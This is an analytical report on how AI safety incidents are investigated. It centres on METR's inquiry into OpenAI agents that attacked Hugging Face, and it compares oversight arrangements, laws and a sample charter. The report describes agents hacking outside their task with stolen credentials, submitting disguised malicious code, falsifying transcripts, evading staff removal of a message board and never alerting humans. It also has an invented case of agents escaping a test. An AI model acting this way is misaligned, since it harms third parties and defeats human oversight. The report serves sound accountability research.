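The review period, 26 June to 13 July, left out the first warning, in late May, and the agents' further break-ins to OpenAI's own systems between 13 and 19 July. OpenAI said it chose 26 June because a model first gained administrator access to the affected system that day, and 13 July because that was the day of the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. The transcripts supported the end date, but checking the reason for the start date was outside the investigators' scope. In practice, they saw almost nothing from before 7 July, because OpenAI had wiped the earlier message board when it rebuilt the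 system.

None of the seven questions covered decisions OpenAI's staff made during the incident. Staff let the tests continue after the 27 June alert, and although that decision fell within the agreed dates, the investigators had no mandate to ask about it. An accident board would normally treat such a decision as part of the explanation, as the NTSB treated the controllers' workload in the Washington collision.

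### How later visits filled gaps

OpenAI had planned for two days on site. The inquiry grew to six days over three visits because the investigators listed the weaknesses of each draft and OpenAI invited them back to address those weaknesses.

| Visit in 2026 | Weakness in the previous draft | What OpenAI provided |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | None, as this was the first visit | About 285 transcripts, which staff had found by searching for signs of the break-in |
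| 5–6 August | Unclear how OpenAI had put the data together | Explanations, and time for more experiments |
| 15–16 August | Incomplete set of transcripts | 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the main message board |

The two sets overlapped and together contained about 1,300 transcripts. Staff had chosen the smaller set by looking for signs of a break-in, so investigators couldn't use it alone to tell what share of the agents on the message board joined the attack. With the larger set, Wijk and colleagues could estimate that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 of them took part.

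The investigators also checked how complete the new set of agents was. They drew 100 messages at random from the board, looked for the agent that had written each one, and concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. On the last visit, they also learned that a recurring word in the messages, which they had taken for the name of a project stage, was the name of an agent that organized much of the work.

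Over three visits, the outside investigators spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. By the end, OpenAI let them run its models ten times faster than at the start, so they could search the records more quickly.

But the investigators could not run the unreleased research model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI had deactivated it and said its own researchers could not use it either. So the investigators couldn't reproduce the behavior or test what would have changed it, which METR's framework had treated as necessary for a thorough inquiry. They also had to take OpenAI's word on some points, including that nobody had redacted the transcripts and that nothing critical had happened between 26 June and 6 July.

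The extra visits improved the report considerably, and OpenAI deserves credit for offering them. But the company was not required to do so, and if it had kept to the original two days, the public report would have been based on fewer than a quarter of the transcripts.

### Using a suspect to read the evidence

The three investigators could not have read all 1,300 transcripts themselves. Even if each transcript had contained only a million words, one person reading 250 words a minute would have needed about 87,000 hours, or more than 40 working years. They therefore had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, do most of the reading, and used about $400,000 in free computing credits from the company. Copies of the same model had made up about 5% of the agents in the attack.

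The model's copies wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators sometimes took a long time to notice mistakes in it. One copy left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

The model also tended to take the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-sounding description. The copy of the model that reviewed this did not make the agent's deception clear. A second copy suggested that the first might have been too harsh, since other agents had approved the change. Anthropic's monitor had made a similar mistake with Mythos 5.

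Wijk and colleagues did not catch the model lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed. The transcripts were not fully reliable either, because agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of them. The cases found were minor and easy to spot, and the investigators thought more extensive tampering was unlikely but could not rule it out.

A model from another company might have been less likely to excuse OpenAI's agents, but OpenAI would have had to send confidential transcripts to a competitor or install a freely available model on its own systems. Using no AI would have limited the inquiry to a small sample.

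The number of messages is close to a simple count, but the findings about the agents' motives depend much more on the model's judgment. The report concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked, and less to steal answers. To examine this, the investigators had the model label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. It labeled 97 as wanting information about the scoring and 89 as wanting solutions or other agents' records. When it had to choose a main motive, it chose the scoring for about 60 and the solutions or records for about 30. The investigators had no time to check the labels carefully and thought the two motives were often hard to tell apart, so the ranking of motives is fairly tentative.

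### Redactions and future invitations

OpenAI could redact any non-public information in the report except a general description of the inquiry's scope and terms, which it had agreed from the start to allow. The private version contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI permitted 30, and the published report paraphrases the rest. OpenAI also removed some details of how the unreleased model had been trained and used. The investigators could tell readers whether a removal affected their conclusions, and they stated that nothing important was missing except where the report says so.

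OpenAI's comments went beyond confidential information. The investigators made corrections in response, and also changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of some passages.

In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues write that METR needs good working relationships with AI companies, and that a report that embarrassed OpenAI might discourage other developers from inviting investigators in. They admit that these concerns affected some of their judgment calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, but they stand by their substantive conclusions.

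Few investigators admit this kind of pressure, though many must feel it. Like Charles Edwards at Homeland Security, METR's staff wanted something that only the organization under investigation could give them. But they were not seeking a job, as he was, and nothing suggests that they changed a finding.

METR's refusal to take a fee does little about this, because METR can raise money elsewhere but needs OpenAI's permission to investigate inside the company. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so the $400,000 in credits was worth less than 1% of its recent fundraising.

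OpenAI continued to work with METR after the August report. In October METR published the results of a three-week test in which one METR employee and one Redwood employee found new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring. OpenAI signed another agreement with METR in November. A company can evidently tolerate some criticism, although we can't know how OpenAI would have responded to a blunter report.

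### Whether the inquiry was independent

Critics argue that OpenAI controlled too much of the inquiry for it to count as independent. The company chose the investigators, the dates and the questions, supplied the evidence and the model that analyzed it, and could remove material from the report. It could also decline to invite the investigators again. Yet it could still tell the public that outsiders had investigated. By contrast, a safety board like the NTSB does not need an airline's permission to start work, and the airline does not edit its report.

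Defenders of the inquiry reply that the realistic alternative was to have no outside investigators. OpenAI had no obligation to invite METR, and without METR the public would have had only the company's account. The investigators arrived while OpenAI was still working out what had happened, and published four weeks later. Following METR's full framework would probably have taken much longer. The investigators also disclosed the restrictions, so readers could decide how much to discount the findings.

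The outside investigators published findings that were unflattering to OpenAI. Agents often recognized that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human to the misconduct, and none in which an agent tried to.

I think the defenders are right to trust the report's findings, though the critics are right about its limited scope. The report is a credible account of what the agents did, because its evidence was extensive and its conclusions were uncomfortable for OpenAI, which could have redacted them. It is not evidence that OpenAI managed the tests competently, because the agreement excluded that question. People may still mistake the report for a finding that the company did nothing wrong.

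The question of a wider pattern, which the inquiry excluded, has since reached the courts. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November and that its attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". These are a plaintiff's allegations, but an inquiry with a wider scope could have given the public some independent evidence about them three months earlier.

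The argument that some access is better than none also depends on narrow inquiries not replacing fuller ones. METR's framework presents narrow inquiries as a first step. A company that stops there gets much of the public credit for openness while the questions about causes remain unanswered.

### METR at Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic agreed to let METR investigate the Claude incidents for an initial eight weeks, with an option to extend. In late November, METR's list of publications did not include a report on the investigation. But the list is incomplete (it omits the August report on OpenAI), and the initial eight weeks would have ended in late October at the earliest, so the absence is not evidence that anyone has delayed or blocked a report.

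METR published two other reviews of Anthropic that autumn, under different terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal version of that report. Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review. It made no redactions, and METR adjusted some wording after the company's comments but changed no conclusions.

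The other review examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this work was separate from METR's inquiry into the hacking incidents. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR spent about 11 weeks interviewing staff and analyzing internal data that Anthropic supplied. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and concluded that the company's public risk report understated the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but says they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

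Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, so it had a commercial reason to prefer a milder report. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether the findings depended on the redacted material.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the extensive redactions made METR's work harder for others to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. This is a reasonable argument for withholding a training method. But redactions also leave readers to trust METR's reading of evidence they cannot see, so METR's independence matters more when more is redacted.

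#### Employee-level access

In mid-October, Anthropic gave six METR employees access close to that of its own risk assessment teams. They can use company laptops, office space and internal systems, but cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can still require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can dispute these publicly without revealing what they cover. Since the terms mention incidents, they presumably also apply to the inquiry into the Claude break-ins.

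Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. One of its sources said Anthropic had recently become more open in the talks. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR published its preferred terms, including private interviews with staff and timely publication.

Anthropic is setting up three levels of access for outside evaluators. At the lowest, evaluators carry out narrow reviews and need permission to publish. At the middle level, they see more and can publish without permission, subject to redactions that they can contest. METR is the only evaluator at the highest level. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is at the lowest, so Anthropic could still block publication of its review of the company's work on chemical and biological weapons.

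Anthropic compares the arrangement to the inspectors that bank regulators station permanently inside the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The daily work may well be similar, particularly because Anthropic has encouraged its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues. But a bank cannot choose or remove its inspectors, because their authority comes from the law.

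### OpenAI's embedded assessors

An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator who works on an AI company's premises with access to internal models, records and staff. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September to match Anthropic's commitment to admit embedded assessors. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations. It said the agreements also supported its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement between AI companies and the US government.

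The table draws on Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, which quotes OpenAI's and the assessors' announcements at length.

| Assessor | Task | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
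| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with no public results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

These assessments examine current models and safeguards, not past incidents. METR's comes closest to covering the causes that OpenAI excluded in August, because METR can examine how a model behaves at different points in training. OpenAI acknowledged that the scope is narrower than METR had proposed. A second, broader assessment would cover OpenAI's monitoring, but it still depends on OpenAI and METR agreeing on its scope.

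Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues they fall well short of Altman's pledge. The assessors cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and none of them will check whether the company follows its own safety commitments. Mikita Balesni, one of the three dismissed safety researchers, recalled that outside evaluators were still negotiating over small improvements in access during his last week. He and his two former colleagues have their own dispute with the company, but the published terms support their point that this is not employee-level access.

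#### Talking to staff

OpenAI lets the assessors hold substantive conversations only with staff on an approved list, and they must involve its management before approaching anyone else, according to *Independent researchers claim OpenAI communication protocols hinder deep safety audits*, an article in the Russian outlet Pravda.ru that quotes OpenAI's comments to NPR. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list, that the industry has no established standards for this work, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

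The list protects trade secrets and makes it clear to employees whom they may talk to, which seems not to have been clear to Korbak. But it is a poor way to find out what managers don't know or don't want to discuss, because an engineer with a complaint about her manager is unlikely to raise it if management has to arrange the meeting.

Apollo has also agreed to publish information from these conversations only if it establishes the information independently or obtains a formal statement from OpenAI confirming it. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for two days, and no log survives. If OpenAI declines to confirm this, Apollo can report that the company declined and how that limits its conclusions, but not what the engineer said. The rule keeps Apollo from publishing gossip or honest mistakes, but it also lets OpenAI decide whether Apollo can publish anything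 that only OpenAI employees know.

### The three arrangements compared

| | Inquiry at OpenAI, August | METR at Anthropic, autumn | Embedded assessors at OpenAI, from November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Seven questions about one attack | Risks, incidents and practices | Four tasks, mainly on training and safeguards |
| Access | Records that OpenAI supplied, and nine researchers | Close to that of the risk assessment teams | Selected models and records, and approved staff |
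| Payment | No fee, but about $400,000 in credits | No fee to METR | No fee to METR |
| Redaction | Any non-public information | Narrow categories set in advance | For Apollo, confidential information |
| Duration | Six days on site | Eight weeks at first for the incident inquiry | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo |
| Publication | After OpenAI's review | No veto for Anthropic | Two reports from Apollo, with limits on Transluce |

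The arrangements differ most in what happens when the company and the investigators disagree. In August, OpenAI and the investigators tried to agree on wording that described each redaction. If they failed, the investigators could only state at the top of the report that something important was missing. At Anthropic, METR can publicly argue that a redaction was unjustified. Apollo's terms at OpenAI bar redactions made simply because a finding is unfavorable, and let Apollo explain how any removal affects its conclusions.

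In each case, the outsider can put pressure on the company mainly by going public. This works if the company fears embarrassment and the outsider knows what is missing. It is much less effective when the company never handed over the relevant record. Going public could also mean the outsider isn't invited again, so we expect evaluators to do it only in serious disputes.

The rules on conflicts of interest mostly concern money. Anthropic expects its evaluators to hold no shares in the developer and take no funding from it, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. METR's policy is to reduce conflicts where possible and disclose the rest in its reports. In August, for example, its investigators disclosed that they had been thinking about future invitations.

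Goodfire's independence from OpenAI is harder to judge. Mowshowitz thinks the company's new role looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Turning down that much money suggests Goodfire values its autonomy. But if a sale remains possible, its owners have an incentive to stay on good terms with OpenAI, and a ban on holding OpenAI shares would not remove that incentive.

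## Which designs suit AI safety incidents

METR and the other outside evaluators enter AI companies by invitation, and they arrive after the company has made its first decisions. On 20 July, OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack. The outside investigators started work nine days later, after OpenAI's own staff had decided what to switch off and whom to tell. An AI company therefore needs a competent internal investigator even if it later admits outsiders. It can borrow most of the designs older institutions use, but some depend on conditions AI companies lack.

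### What limits the transfer

An inspector general can report a finding to Congress even if the agency head dislikes it. A company investigator has no legislature to report to, and may breach a confidentiality agreement by taking a finding outside the company without the board's approval.

Serious cases are also rare. If an office completes five investigations a year, a single case moves its substantiation rate by 20 percentage points, so directors can't judge the office by its statistics. They could instead have outsiders review closed cases, or simulate a break-in and time how long staff take to detect it.

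Trade secrets and security risks make AI incident files harder to publish than police files. A police force can remove the names from a file and release the rest, but an AI company's file might still show a competitor how to train a model or a criminal how to repeat an attack.

AI safety investigations often examine a model. Punishing a model is pointless because the threat of dismissal doesn't deter it, so finding the cause of the incident matters more. Investigators can restart a copy of the model from a point before the incident and change one fact at a time, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, which police investigators cannot do with an officer. However, the model may behave differently if it recognizes the rerun as a test.

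Finally, people cannot read all the evidence. Investigators need AI to read most of it, and the AI sometimes excuses the agents it is reading about. Human checks can at least put a limit on its error rate. If the AI misreads a share p of all passages, the chance that people find no errors in n randomly chosen passages is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If an AI misreads 1% of passages, a sample of 300 has about a 5% chance of containing no errors. So if a check of 300 passages finds no errors, the AI probably misreads no more than about 1% of passages overall. At 2,000 words a passage, one person could check the sample in about 40 hours. But if only one passage in 10,000 contains a plan to hide evidence, a sample of 300 has only a 3% chance of including it, so investigators need targeted searches for such rare events.

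### Proposals for internal and outside audit

*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) made the original case for giving AI companies the kind of auditors that banks have. Schuett argues that directors work part-time and learn about risks from executives, who may tell them what they want to hear. Internal auditors who report directly to the board would give it another source of information. They could sit in on meetings and interview staff to find out whether the company follows its safety framework or only goes through the formalities.

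Schuett also suggests that employees could take concerns to the auditors, who would be easier to trust than management and would keep sensitive information inside the company. He concedes that auditors do not typically do this job, that senior managers can capture an audit team, and that few people understand both auditing and advanced AI.

An auditor checks whether a company's alerts reach someone who can stop a test, while an investigator asks why nobody stopped the test on 27 June. Both need independence and access, so one office could do both jobs, but whoever approved an alert system should not investigate its failure.

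In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) favor an internal chief auditor who brings in outside specialists. The most sensitive material can then stay with employees, while the outsiders add expertise and credibility. A fully outsourced function is faster to set up, but it exposes more secrets to people who know the company less well.

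Annual audits are the professional norm, but Gomez and colleagues point out that findings can go stale within months at a fast-changing company. They suggest an unscheduled review after a serious incident, which can give limited assurance within six to eight weeks. That figure comes from the Global Fund, which finances health programs, so it may be too short for a review of thousands of agents' records.

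Auditors' access limits what they can conclude. They can confirm that a rule exists by reading policies, but they need interviews and incident records to find out whether people follow it, and logs to test whether the technical controls work. Gomez and colleagues say that auditors who cannot see this material should offer only limited assurance and explain how the gaps affect their conclusions.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) would rely on outside auditors instead. They define four levels of assurance and consider the top two unachievable for now. At the lowest level, auditors spend a few weeks or months on one system with limited inside information. At the second, auditors spend at least several months, review internal documents and interview people across the company. At the highest, continuous checks could detect deliberate deception by the company.

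By these definitions, the August inquiry at OpenAI was closest to the lowest level, and METR's employee-level access at Anthropic probably allows work at the next level up.

Brundage and colleagues also warn against auditing a company's best-known product and assuming that the rest is equally safe. An unreleased research model ran about 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack, so even a completely accurate audit of ChatGPT could have missed the danger. Brundage and colleagues want serious incidents to trigger new reviews, and boards to receive the full reports even when the public gets a redacted version.

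Several contributors to the paper work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could gain work or influence if companies adopted its proposals. To discourage auditors from trying to please the companies that pay them, the paper calls for disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies, and a body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

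### The designs, one by one

#### A board committee that controls dismissal

Under this design, a committee of independent directors would appoint the head of investigations and set their pay, and only that committee could dismiss them. The managers who ran a failed test could then neither stop the inquiry nor punish the person leading it. *Slaughter* limits the job protection that Congress can give officials, but a company can promise its investigator a fixed term and dismissal only for stated causes. If the board broke that promise, a court would probably award the investigator money rather than order the company to give the job back.

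The directors are the weak point because they also want the company to succeed and may side with a popular chief executive. After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, staff and the public criticized the decision, Altman returned, and some of the directors left. An investigator should therefore be able to report an obstructed inquiry to someone outside the company, such as a named evaluator or a state agency.

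#### A protected budget with computing power

An investigator needs computing power as well as money to rerun a model or search its records. The August inquiry at OpenAI used about $400,000 in computing credits on 1,300 transcripts, or roughly $300 each. At that price, reading the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first review would cost about $42 million. A cheap filter that passed 2% of the runs would cut this to less than $1 million, but investigators would not read any attacks it failed to flag.

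A company could reserve a fixed share of its computing power for investigators. Leaving those chips idle between incidents would be expensive, so other teams could use them until the investigators needed them back. Chicago's disputes over its budget floors suggest that the company should also count the share and the total in the same way. Otherwise, a finance department could meet a 0.1% floor with old chips that no other team wants.

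#### Standing access and preserved records

Standing access would let investigators read logs, run models and interview staff without asking for permission each time, which would remove the delays that the intelligence inspector general described to Congress. It would also create a security risk, because an investigator who can open everything is an attractive target for spies. Companies can limit the risk by recording each search and keeping the most sensitive work on their own premises.

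Investigators' access is of little use if the records no longer exist. OpenAI accidentally wiped its agents' first message board and deactivated the main model involved in the attack. A company could automatically copy test records and models into an archive that the testing teams cannot alter. The archive should include logs of agents' actions made from outside their environment, since agents at OpenAI falsified some of their own transcripts. It would also hold customers' data and dangerous models, so it would need strict limits on access and a deletion date.

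#### Staged deadlines

Investigators can usually establish what happened long before they know why. A company could publish the basic facts within a week and the causes within three months, both counted from the first credible alert.

Deadlines without a penalty have done little to speed up inspectors general, and a time bar gives people under investigation a reason to obstruct. If the investigators are late, the board committee could instead publish the reason for the delay and decide whether outsiders should take over.

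#### Separate tracks for causes and misconduct

Safety investigators would not share their interviews with managers or put them in personnel files. A misconduct investigator would interview the same staff again if necessary.

However, AI companies have nothing like the statute that protects people who give evidence to England's health safety investigator. Even if a company promises not to discipline an engineer over her safety interview, a court could still order it to hand the interview over. If lawyers conduct the interviews to keep them privileged, the company may be reluctant to publish what it learned.

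#### Review before discipline, but not before containment

Staff should be able to stop a dangerous test at once, and the company should be able to suspend someone's access the same day, because it can reverse both decisions. Dismissal is much harder to undo, so someone who took no part in the investigation should hear from the accused first. At OpenAI, such a reviewer might have settled whether the dismissed researchers had permission for what they shared.

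Stopping tests also delays work. Suppose a company gets 200 severe alerts a year, of which four are real, and staff dismiss 150 of the false ones within half an hour. If the other 46 false alarms each stop a test for six hours, the company loses 276 hours of testing a year, spread over all its teams. Most companies could accept that loss to catch four real escapes.

Review before dismissal may take weeks, and investigators may drop weaker cases to avoid the review. In a small company, everyone senior enough to review a case may also know the accused.

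#### Outside referral when executives are involved

A company can commit in advance to sending a misconduct case to outside investigators when an executive's conduct is in question. Executives at AI companies approve most large training runs and tests, so if their approval alone triggered a referral, nearly every incident would go outside. The commitment should apply when someone alleges that an executive ignored a warning, misled the investigators or ordered staff to break a rule.

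Someone inside the company could still decide that an allegation doesn't count. An outside firm could prevent this by reading every complaint that names an executive. The company would also need to agree on several possible investigators beforehand, because the few people with the right skills often depend on AI companies for work or access.

### What the law requires

California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on the most advanced ("frontier") AI models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as variations on one template. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* calls federal legislation unlikely in the near term and argues that the three laws together have become a national standard.

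| | First incident report | Audit | Employees' concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No annual outside audit | Anonymous internal channel, and a ban on retaliation |
| New York | 72 hours | No annual outside audit | Law firms' summaries differ |
| Illinois | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Annual outside audit from 2028 | Anonymous internal channel, and a ban on retaliation |
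| EU | Two to 15 days under the code of practice, depending on severity | The board or a similar body oversees assurance, which internal auditors can provide | Internal channels and a ban on retaliation under the EU's whistleblower directive |

Crowell & Moring list whistleblower protections among the duties in all three states, including New York, but Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) compares Illinois's protections only with California's.

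Illinois has the most detailed rules. Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) confirms the 72-hour limit and says that large developers must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a large developer that fails to report an incident or arrange an audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

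The engrossed bill of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the signed act, defines a "critical safety incident" narrowly. It lists four kinds. Two require a death or an injury. A third requires harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, but only if the deception occurs outside a test of that behavior and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

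The Hugging Face attack killed nobody, so only the last kind could apply. OpenAI's agents rebuilt a message board that staff had removed, and some falsified their transcripts. But a lawyer could argue that the agents hid little from OpenAI, or that the episode did not raise the risk of a catastrophe. Under this definition, a company might not have to report an attack that led two of the largest developers to change how they run tests.

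An incident report also requires little investigation. Under the engrossed bill, the developer states the date, describes the incident briefly and explains why it qualifies. It may amend the report later but does not have to. The public cannot obtain the report through a freedom of information request, and the state's annual summaries, due from 2029, will be anonymous. The EU code comes closer to requiring an investigation, because it calls for a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

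The annual audit could partly make up for this. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* confirms that auditors must have expertise in frontier safety, have no financial conflicts and assess the company's internal controls. Under the engrossed bill, they also check whether the company follows its published safety framework, which must describe how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. The auditor sees unredacted documents, though the company can forbid note-taking or require the auditor to work on its premises. The company publishes a redacted report within 30 days, and must describe and justify its redactions. But the audit may come many months after an incident, when staff have left or forgotten details.

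The Illinois rules on retaliation protect disclosures about violations of the act, but under the engrossed bill they cover only employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. A recruiter who saw an executive ordering staff to hide an incident might have no protection under this law.

### What the White House accord adds

Six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, calls it a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers. The company monitors its models, and an internal team and an outside auditor or evaluator each check whether the monitoring works. An independent board committee receives reports from both and makes sure managers fix the problems.

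The committee is the most useful addition, since the state laws do not clearly require one. It would let an investigator report above the managers who run the tests. But a company could set up the committee and still let managers dismiss the investigator. The accord also names no common auditor or testing method. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that the document is one page long and that President Trump called the approach "self-policing".

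### A public investigator for AI incidents

Senator Edward Markey has proposed a federal Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations. According to ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*, the board would have five members, could issue subpoenas and would have to publish its findings, but would not regulate anyone. It would also run a system for reporting near misses anonymously. A company could no longer choose its investigators or exclude awkward questions, as OpenAI did in August.

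The bill follows the aviation model and has some of the same weaknesses. According to SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks*, the president would appoint the board's members with the Senate's approval, and after *Slaughter* he might be able to dismiss them at will. The board would need help from the company whose model caused the damage, and no rival would know that model well enough to challenge the company's account. Anonymous reporting may also work less well than in aviation, because so few companies train frontier models that a detailed report could identify its source.

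Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would require developers to report incidents but would not create an investigator. According to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, developers would have seven days to tell the Commerce Department about dangerous activity, including attempts to evade human oversight, even if nobody gets hurt. The bill would therefore probably cover more cases like the Hugging Face attack than Illinois's definition does.

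*Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports support in both parties for a review board. In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, Baird (2026) thinks Congress is unprepared to legislate and proposes a bipartisan commission to work out the government's role. She would still require embedded reviewers right away. Waiting for a commission could produce a better law, but companies would investigate themselves in the meantime.

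### A sample charter

A company could adopt the following charter now, without any new law. The numbers are illustrative.

| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
| Reporting line | The board's safety committee appoints the head of investigations for five years and alone can dismiss them. It gives its reasons to a named outside evaluator. |
| Budget | Investigators control 0.1% of the company's computing power and can reclaim it from other teams within an hour. |
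| Access | Investigators can read logs, run models and interview staff in private. The company records each search. |
| Records | An archive that testing teams cannot alter keeps test records and models for two years. |
| Deadlines | The clock starts at the first credible alert. Facts are due in seven days and causes in 90. The committee publishes the reason for any delay. |
| Safety interviews | Managers never see them. Investigators pass on a concern only if it involves lying, deliberate harm or a continuing danger. |
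| Containment and discipline | On-call staff can stop any test. Nobody loses their job before an uninvolved reviewer has heard from them. |
| Executives | An outside investigator takes any misconduct case that questions an executive's conduct. |

### An invented incident under the charter

Norvale, an imaginary AI company, is testing how well its agents repair software. In the table, "evidence" means a documented case shows that the rule helped or that lacking it caused harm. "Analogy" means the rule comes from another kind of institution and nobody has tested it in an AI company.

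| Time after the alert | What happens | Basis for the choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 hours | A monitor reports that agents are sending data to an unknown server. | |
| 30 minutes | The on-call engineer cannot show that the alert is false and stops the test. | Evidence: OpenAI let its test continue after an alert in June. |
| 1 hour | The archive locks the records and a copy of the model. | Evidence: OpenAI lost its agents' early messages. |
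| 9 hours | Investigators find that agents used a stolen password to enter a parcel company's systems. Norvale warns the company. | Evidence: the two victims that Anthropic first reached had noticed nothing. |
| 20 hours | Norvale's lawyers doubt that state law requires a report. The head of investigations tells the board committee and notifies the state anyway. | Analogy: inspectors general report to Congress. |
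| Day 3 | In a safety interview, an engineer says she muted an earlier alert because a vice president had told teams not to stop tests before a product launch. | Analogy: aviation and health investigators protect witnesses. |
| Day 4 | An outside investigator takes over the misconduct case. | Evidence: Veterans Affairs let an executive's friend handle a complaint about him. |
| Day 7 | Norvale publishes the facts without an explanation. | Evidence: Anthropic had to revise its early explanation. |
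| Weeks 2–5 | Investigators rerun the model, and two AI systems from different developers read the transcripts. | Evidence for rerunning the model, from Anthropic. Using two readers is untested. |
| Week 10 | The outside investigator sends the vice president a draft finding, and a reviewer hears from him. | Analogy: Justice Department lawyers can comment on draft findings. |
| Week 13 | Norvale publishes the causes. | Analogy: accident boards report facts first and causes later. |

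Most of the evidence here is a single case, which shows that something can go wrong but not how often the rule would prevent it.

The engineer's interview on day 3 is the hardest moment, because the safety investigators promised her that managers would not see it, but other teams may still be muting alerts on the vice president's orders. Because the danger is continuing, the charter lets the safety investigators pass on the concern. They tell the outside investigator to look into instructions about stopping tests, but do not send him the interview or her name. The outside investigator finds the order in the vice president's messages to four teams. Norvale cancels it the same day, long before anyone decides whether giving it was misconduct. In a team of five, the vice president may still guess who talked, so the charter can protect her job better than her anonymity.

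Investigators suspect that the agents looked for answers elsewhere because many of the software faults in the test were impossible to repair. To test this, they restart the saved model 200 times with the original tasks, and it tries to leave the test environment in 62 runs. When they give it tasks it can solve, it tries in four of 200. Impossible tasks explain most of the attempts, but a 2% rate is still dangerous at a company that runs thousands of tests. Norvale therefore fixes the tasks and also cuts the test environment's connection to the internet.

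In week 10, the vice president says he meant teams to ignore only alerts they had already checked. His messages are ambiguous, so the reviewer questions two recipients, which a review of the file alone would not allow. Both say he told them to mute everything. The reviewer upholds the finding against him and clears the engineer, who had followed a direct order and reported it when asked.
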